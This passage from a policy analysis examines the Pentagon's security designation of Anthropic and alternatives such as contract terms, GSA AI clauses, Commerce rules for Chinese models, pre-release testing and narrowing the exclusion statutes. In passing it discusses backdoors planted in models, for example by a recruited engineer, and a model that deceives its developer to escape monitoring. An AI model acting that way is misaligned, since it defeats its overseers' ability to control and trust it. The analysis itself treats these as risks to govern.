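This is a persuasive case for giving the Pentagon the last word on what it buys, but it does not show that the Pentagon needed to call Anthropic a security threat. Lawfare lists ordinary steps the Pentagon could have taken instead: ending contracts for convenience, declining to renew them, and telling prime contractors on particular contracts not to use Anthropic as a subcontractor. These steps would have been slower than a single exclusion, and contractors might have missed some uses of Claude. But they would have preserved the Pentagon's authority without damaging Anthropic's business with everyone else.

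The appeal to elected officials also weakens Hegseth's case in one respect, because members of Congress are elected too, and they made the exclusion power conditional on an explanation that he did not give them.

Anthropic's prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare was at least partly a warning about its product rather than an attempt to make policy, since the company thought Claude would make mistakes. Amodei told the Pentagon in a January 15 email that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of "how these particular models behave", including their failure modes. A crane maker that states a maximum load is not claiming a veto over construction. The prohibition on mass surveillance rested more on a view about what governments should do, and the argument that elected officials should decide is considerably stronger there.

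### The next vendor

Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Ordinarily, a developer that turns down a Pentagon contract loses only that contract. After the September ruling, it may also lose its place in other companies' military work and gain a public reputation as a security risk, so it has much more reason to give way. CCIA supported Anthropic in the case, but it fairly describes the statute, as the court now reads it, as a "potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement".

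Anthropic appears to be the only American company that officials have designated under either section. The other publicly known exclusions under FASCSA concern the Swiss company Acronis and the Chinese company DeepSeek. No threat against a second American developer has become public, but that is weak evidence that nobody has made one. Section 3252 allows secret designations, and a threat made during contract talks leaves no official record. The public knows about Hegseth's ultimatum because Anthropic rejected it and then described it, and a developer that gave in would have little reason to tell anyone.

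## What would govern these risks better?

An official with a broad power to exclude suppliers may use it to deal with a contract dispute, a Chinese company that Beijing can command, or a model that misbehaves on its own. More specific tools exist for each problem, although several are unfinished and none would have given the Pentagon everything it wanted from Anthropic.

### Disputes about permitted uses

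An agency that dislikes a supplier's usage policy can buy from someone else. If it has already signed a contract, it can normally terminate for convenience, which means paying for the work done so far and ending the contract without accusing the supplier of a breach. The agency can do either without making a national security finding or warning the supplier's other customers to stay away. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon could have used its ordinary powers to remove Claude from its national security systems, and that Anthropic was willing to help.

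The Pentagon took longer than its 180-day deadline to move its classified AI work off Anthropic. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), the Pentagon's chief technology officer said it had moved about 90% of the work by September, about seven months after Hegseth's announcement, and expected to finish that month. If the original contract had obliged Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for nine months after notice, it would have covered the whole move.

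The Pentagon objected that ordinary remedies would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Even if the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, a defence contractor could still sell the Pentagon a system containing Claude. Lin answered by pointing to the rules on debarment, the procedure for barring an irresponsible company from federal contracts. Without a compelling reason, a contractor may not sign a subcontract worth more than $45,000 with a company that an agency has debarred, suspended or proposed to debar. The rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products.

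Her answer is only partly convincing. An agency needs a cause to debar a company, such as fraud or a serious failure to perform, and refusing a new contract term is neither. The off-the-shelf exemption might let contractors keep using commercial Claude, though probably not Claude Gov. Debarment also normally applies across the executive branch, so it would have excluded Anthropic from more of the government than either designation did.

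Lawfare suggested a more practical remedy, a term in the main contractor's contract that rules out Anthropic's models for the contracted work. Officials would have to add the term one contract at a time, but the Pentagon's removal order in March required much the same work.

The two sides can also settle hard cases before anyone depends on the model. Emil Michael objected that a commander might have to call Anthropic during an operation to get an exception. A contract could approve exceptions for certain emergencies in advance, or let the commander go ahead and report afterwards. It could also guarantee the customer's right to keep running its installed version while it looks for another supplier. This would complement technical ways of reducing dependence on one vendor.

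According to Constantin, a presidential memo in June 2026 requires vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. This directly addresses the fear that a vendor could interrupt an operation, and it applies to every vendor, so the government doesn't have to label any of them an adversary. But it doesn't settle which refusals a vendor may train into a model before delivery, and a vendor intent on sabotage would ignore it.

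Congress is considering changes that would strengthen the Pentagon's position as a buyer. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate versions of the 2027 defence bill. The House version would by default give the government "government purpose rights" in software supplied under a defence contract, which generally include the right to modify it for government work. If those rights covered model weights, the Pentagon could remove a model's refusals itself. The Senate version is limited to noncommercial products, which might leave out most frontier models. Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures* reports that the Senate committee's bill would also require competition when the Pentagon buys AI hardware and cloud services, and would favour technology that works with several vendors.

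Congress could also decide by law whether to allow the disputed uses. Techyes (2026) reports that in March 2026 Senator Adam Schiff was drafting a bill to write Anthropic's two limits into law, and Senator Elissa Slotkin had introduced one to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans. If such limits became law, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude the prohibited ones, and Anthropic could probably sign it. Elected officials would also be setting the rules, as the government argues they should. But Congress moves slowly and a statute can't anticipate every use, so vendors and agencies would still have to negotiate over the rest.

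### A standard clause for AI contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA) has tried to write standard terms for AI sold through its Schedule contracts, a catalogue from which agencies buy commercial products at negotiated prices. It published a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6, a week after Hegseth's post, although the document is dated February.

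The draft adopted the Pentagon's position on lawful use. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* explains that companies would have had to grant the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful" use. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) points out that the clause would also have overridden a seller's commercial licence terms. A developer that sold through the catalogue would therefore have been able to enforce little of its usage policy.

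GSA defined "American AI Systems" as those "developed and produced in the United States". The phrase comes from 2025 guidance in which the White House told agencies to favour such products. It is unclear how the definition would apply to an American company's fine-tune of a DeepSeek model, because the company would have produced the final version in the United States but DeepSeek did most of the development in China.

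The disclosure terms were probably the most useful part of GSA's draft clause. Contractors would have had to identify any AI system they used to perform the contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), and Gibson Dunn adds that the draft covered modifications to models. A FASCSA order only requires a contractor to search for information it already has, and the draft clause would have made contractors collect some of the information needed for that search. The clause also included expectations of neutrality, in line with the administration's rules on ideological bias.

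GSA issued the draft clause through its process for updating Schedule contracts instead of ordinary rulemaking and gave companies very little time to comment, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026).

In June GSA proposed a revised clause that focuses on protecting data in language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new version pulls back from the broad licence for any lawful government purpose. It exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties and caps a vendor's liability for the cost of decommissioning its system. The government must also give written notice and a chance to fix a problem before it terminates a contract for cause. Also in June, the Pentagon refused to reconsider excluding Anthropic for rejecting a term much like the licence GSA was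 pulling back from.

Even the March version would not have removed the refusals trained into a model. An agency that needs a model for certain tasks should list those tasks in the contract and test the model on them before accepting it. It might, for example, allow no more than five refusals in 1,000 agreed prompts. A developer may also limit disclosure by calling its training data a trade secret.

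### A rule for AI under foreign control

The Commerce Department took nearly three years to ban one Russian company's software under its ICTS rules. It can also use those rules to restrict a whole class of products, as it did for connected vehicles in January 2025, less than a year after it first asked for comments. The vehicle rule covers automated driving software, and the hardware and software that connect a car to outside networks, when the supplier has a sufficient link to China or Russia. The restrictions begin with model year 2027 for software and model year 2030 for hardware. Companies must certify that they comply, and can ask for permission to make an otherwise banned sale.

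Congress has shown interest in similar class bans. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would stop the Pentagon from buying or using humanoid robots that foreign adversaries produce, develop or control. It would also ban certain foreign suppliers' connected vehicles from Pentagon property.

Commerce does not appear to have proposed an equivalent rule for AI models, though it has most of what it would need to write one. Its general ICTS procedures, finalized in December 2024, already cover technology from suppliers tied to a foreign adversary (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024). A sensible first rule would cover hosted models and AI agents whose operators answer to the Chinese government, when banks, power companies and other critical businesses use them. Unlike the civilian order against DeepSeek, it would apply to private companies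 and to hosted versions of Qwen and Kimi. A phase-in period like the one for cars would give those businesses time to test replacements.

Open-weight models would be harder to cover. The vehicle rule exempts most open-source software, and it exempts older software if no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters it after a cut-off date. A similar exemption would suit a model that an American company downloaded once and runs without the developer's involvement, since the developer can no longer change that copy. However, any backdoor already in the model would remain.

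Banning downloads would also raise a legal problem. The emergency powers statute behind the ICTS rules does not let the president restrict the import of "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges blocked orders against the video app TikTok partly for that reason. A developer that publishes its model's weights for free could argue that the weights count as informational materials too.

A class rule would not stop foreign attackers from using the models it covers. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban could have kept DeepSeek out of American banks' software, but it could not have stopped the attacker from using the model.

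Such a rule would also depend on relations with Beijing. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that officials from several agencies approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies, but the administration held back to avoid friction with China. Being on the list doesn't necessarily stop a developer either. Zhipu is on it, and the chairmen report that in 2026 the company released the most capable open-weight model for hacking that American government testers had identified.

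A milder bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Companies choose Chinese models largely because they are cheap and work well, and this bill does more to address that. But a company could still read the warnings and decide that the savings are worth the risk.

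### Flaws in the models themselves

If every vendor's model has similar flaws, developers are best placed to reduce them. Governments can test models before release and impose duties on the companies that train them.

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the predecessor of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute has also tested models before release. Testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and the developer can fix what they find before anyone buys the model. Such a fix helps every customer, whereas an exclusion protects only the agencies it covers.

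Those agreements were voluntary, so testers had little leverage over a developer that was in a hurry or did not want to take part. Tests are also poor at finding rare behaviours, and the House chairmen warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Outside testers may never see a model that a company keeps for its own research, like the OpenAI prototype in the Hugging Face break-in.

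California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers some of this internal work. It applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from theft. They must also send California summaries of the risks from using models internally and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

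The law defines critical incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A break-in that hurt nobody would have to qualify in another way, for example because the model deceived its developer to escape monitoring and so showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law also relies mainly on each company's own plan, so a company can comply with a weak plan.

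New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. President Trump has opposed separate state rules for AI and in December 2025 ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with his policy. The future of both laws may therefore depend on Congress and the courts.

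The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models on the European market have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model and the machines it runs on. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Constantin notes. It therefore wouldn't settle whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon.

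The American government has also used export controls on domestic developers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the June letter that led Anthropic to shut off its Fable and Mythos models as unprecedented. Unlike exclusion from federal purchasing, export controls can limit misuse abroad, and the government can use them without calling the developer a threat. But the June letter did not fix anything in the models, and, as with the designations, officials imposed it on one company without a general rule that others could read in advance.

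### Narrowing the exclusion powers

Better tools elsewhere would not stop an official from misusing sections 3252 and 4713, so critics have also asked Congress to narrow them. Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026), a March 5 letter to the armed services committees, asked Congress to reserve designations for foreign threats. Its signers included retired admirals, former Pentagon officials and a former CIA director. An industry group quoted in NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down* similarly argued that contract disputes should be settled through negotiation and that designations are for "genuine emergencies".

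These appeals have produced little legislation. Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act to prohibit agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology, but it failed in committee, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. One member objected that Congress had not yet worked out its approach to AI and shouldn't try to settle it in an amendment. Field lists dozens of acquisition and supply chain provisions in the two 2027 defence bills, including a Senate plan for a new office to oversee supply chain risk management, but none narrows either exclusion power.

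Congress could begin by changing the definitions to require officials to show either that a foreign adversary can control or exploit the supplier, or that there is evidence of deceit, such as secret tampering with a product. The first test would have covered Kaspersky without proof of wrongdoing. The second would cover tampering by an unknown person and a developer that hid a restriction from its customer, but not a developer that published the restriction.

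| | Section 4713 today, on the D.C. Circuit's reading | With an adversary link or evidence of deceit required | Another remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beijing can order a supplier to add a backdoor** | Covered | Covered | ICTS rules |
| **An unknown intruder secretly alters an American model** | Covered | Covered, if there is evidence | Disconnect the model |
| **A vendor openly refuses a permitted-use clause** | Covered if it can enforce its restriction | Not covered | Buy from someone else |
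| **A vendor openly threatens to cut off troops during a war** | Covered | Not covered | The June memo, contract terms and a second vendor |
| **A model makes harmful mistakes that nobody intended** | Doubtful | Not covered | Testing and duties on developers |

This amendment is weakest when a supplier openly threatens to interrupt a service during a war. Congress could add a third ground for a supplier that threatens to interrupt a service in breach of its contract. That ground would still not cover a company that had declined to sign a new term.

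A second change would be to separate the person who assesses the risk from the person who negotiates the contract. Congress could restore the intelligence risk assessment that section 3252 required until December 2024, and bar anyone who has recently negotiated with the supplier from writing it. An intelligence official who reports to the Secretary may still find it hard to contradict him, particularly if the Secretary has already announced the result. The interagency council would be more independent, so Congress could require its agreement before any agency designates an American company.

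The third change is advance notice for domestic firms. According to Lin, the D.C. Circuit has held that even groups facing designation as foreign terrorist organisations should normally be able to see and answer the unclassified evidence before they are designated. Section 3252 gives American suppliers no such right, and section 4713 has an undefined exception for urgent cases. Congress could limit that exception to harm that is likely to happen before the supplier can reply and that the agency can't prevent by refusing updates or disconnecting the product. The exception could also cover cases in which notice itself would cause the harm, as in Lin's example of a plan to freeze a terrorist group's money, which the group could move if it knew.

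In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a plan to identify countries whose laws or conduct create serious cybersecurity risks, then list the suppliers those countries control. The Commission could restrict the use of those suppliers' products in critical sectors, and mobile operators would have about three years to remove their equipment. The European Parliament and national governments must approve the plan before it becomes law. A dispute like Anthropic's could hardly trigger it, because a supplier's refusal to accept a contract term is not evidence of foreign control. Constantin notes that a European laboratory that refused a military use would rely on its contract and have no designation to challenge. The plan would be little help, though, against a European supplier that criminals had compromised.

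### A compromised American vendor

Officials may need to move quickly against an American company too, and a narrower law could slow them down. Suppose an intelligence agency hears that a foreign service has recruited an engineer at an American AI developer, and the Army is about to install the company's new model. The tip is classified, nobody has found any tampering, and tests would probably miss a well-hidden backdoor. If the Army has to gather evidence, wait for an independent assessment and notify the company, the engineer may hear of the investigation and destroy any remaining evidence.

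Drafting can deal with much of this. A credible report of a foreign agent inside the company would satisfy the adversary test without proof of tampering, and officials could postpone notice to avoid alerting the engineer. The Army could also refuse to install the new model while officials investigated.

A compromised product that is already running is more urgent, but officials have acted quickly in such cases without excluding the supplier. In December 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malware in updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software managed networks across the government. The US later attributed the attack to Russian intelligence. On the night of December 13, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected products at once and report back by noon the next day. Its authority over the security of the agencies'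 networks let it do this without finding that SolarWinds was an adversary. The Pentagon can give similar orders for its own systems.

The objection is stronger for contractors' computers, which an agency usually can't disconnect. It is also stronger when officials have good reason to suspect a supplier but can't yet say who is responsible. Congress could let an agency head immediately exclude the supplier from sensitive work for 30 days, with written reasons. The order would lapse unless an independent assessor confirmed the risk. The agency would send it only to the contractors that need to act on it, since a public announcement could ruin a small company before anyone had checked the evidence. Congress would also have to limit renewals so that officials couldn't keep a supplier out indefinitely with a series of temporary orders.
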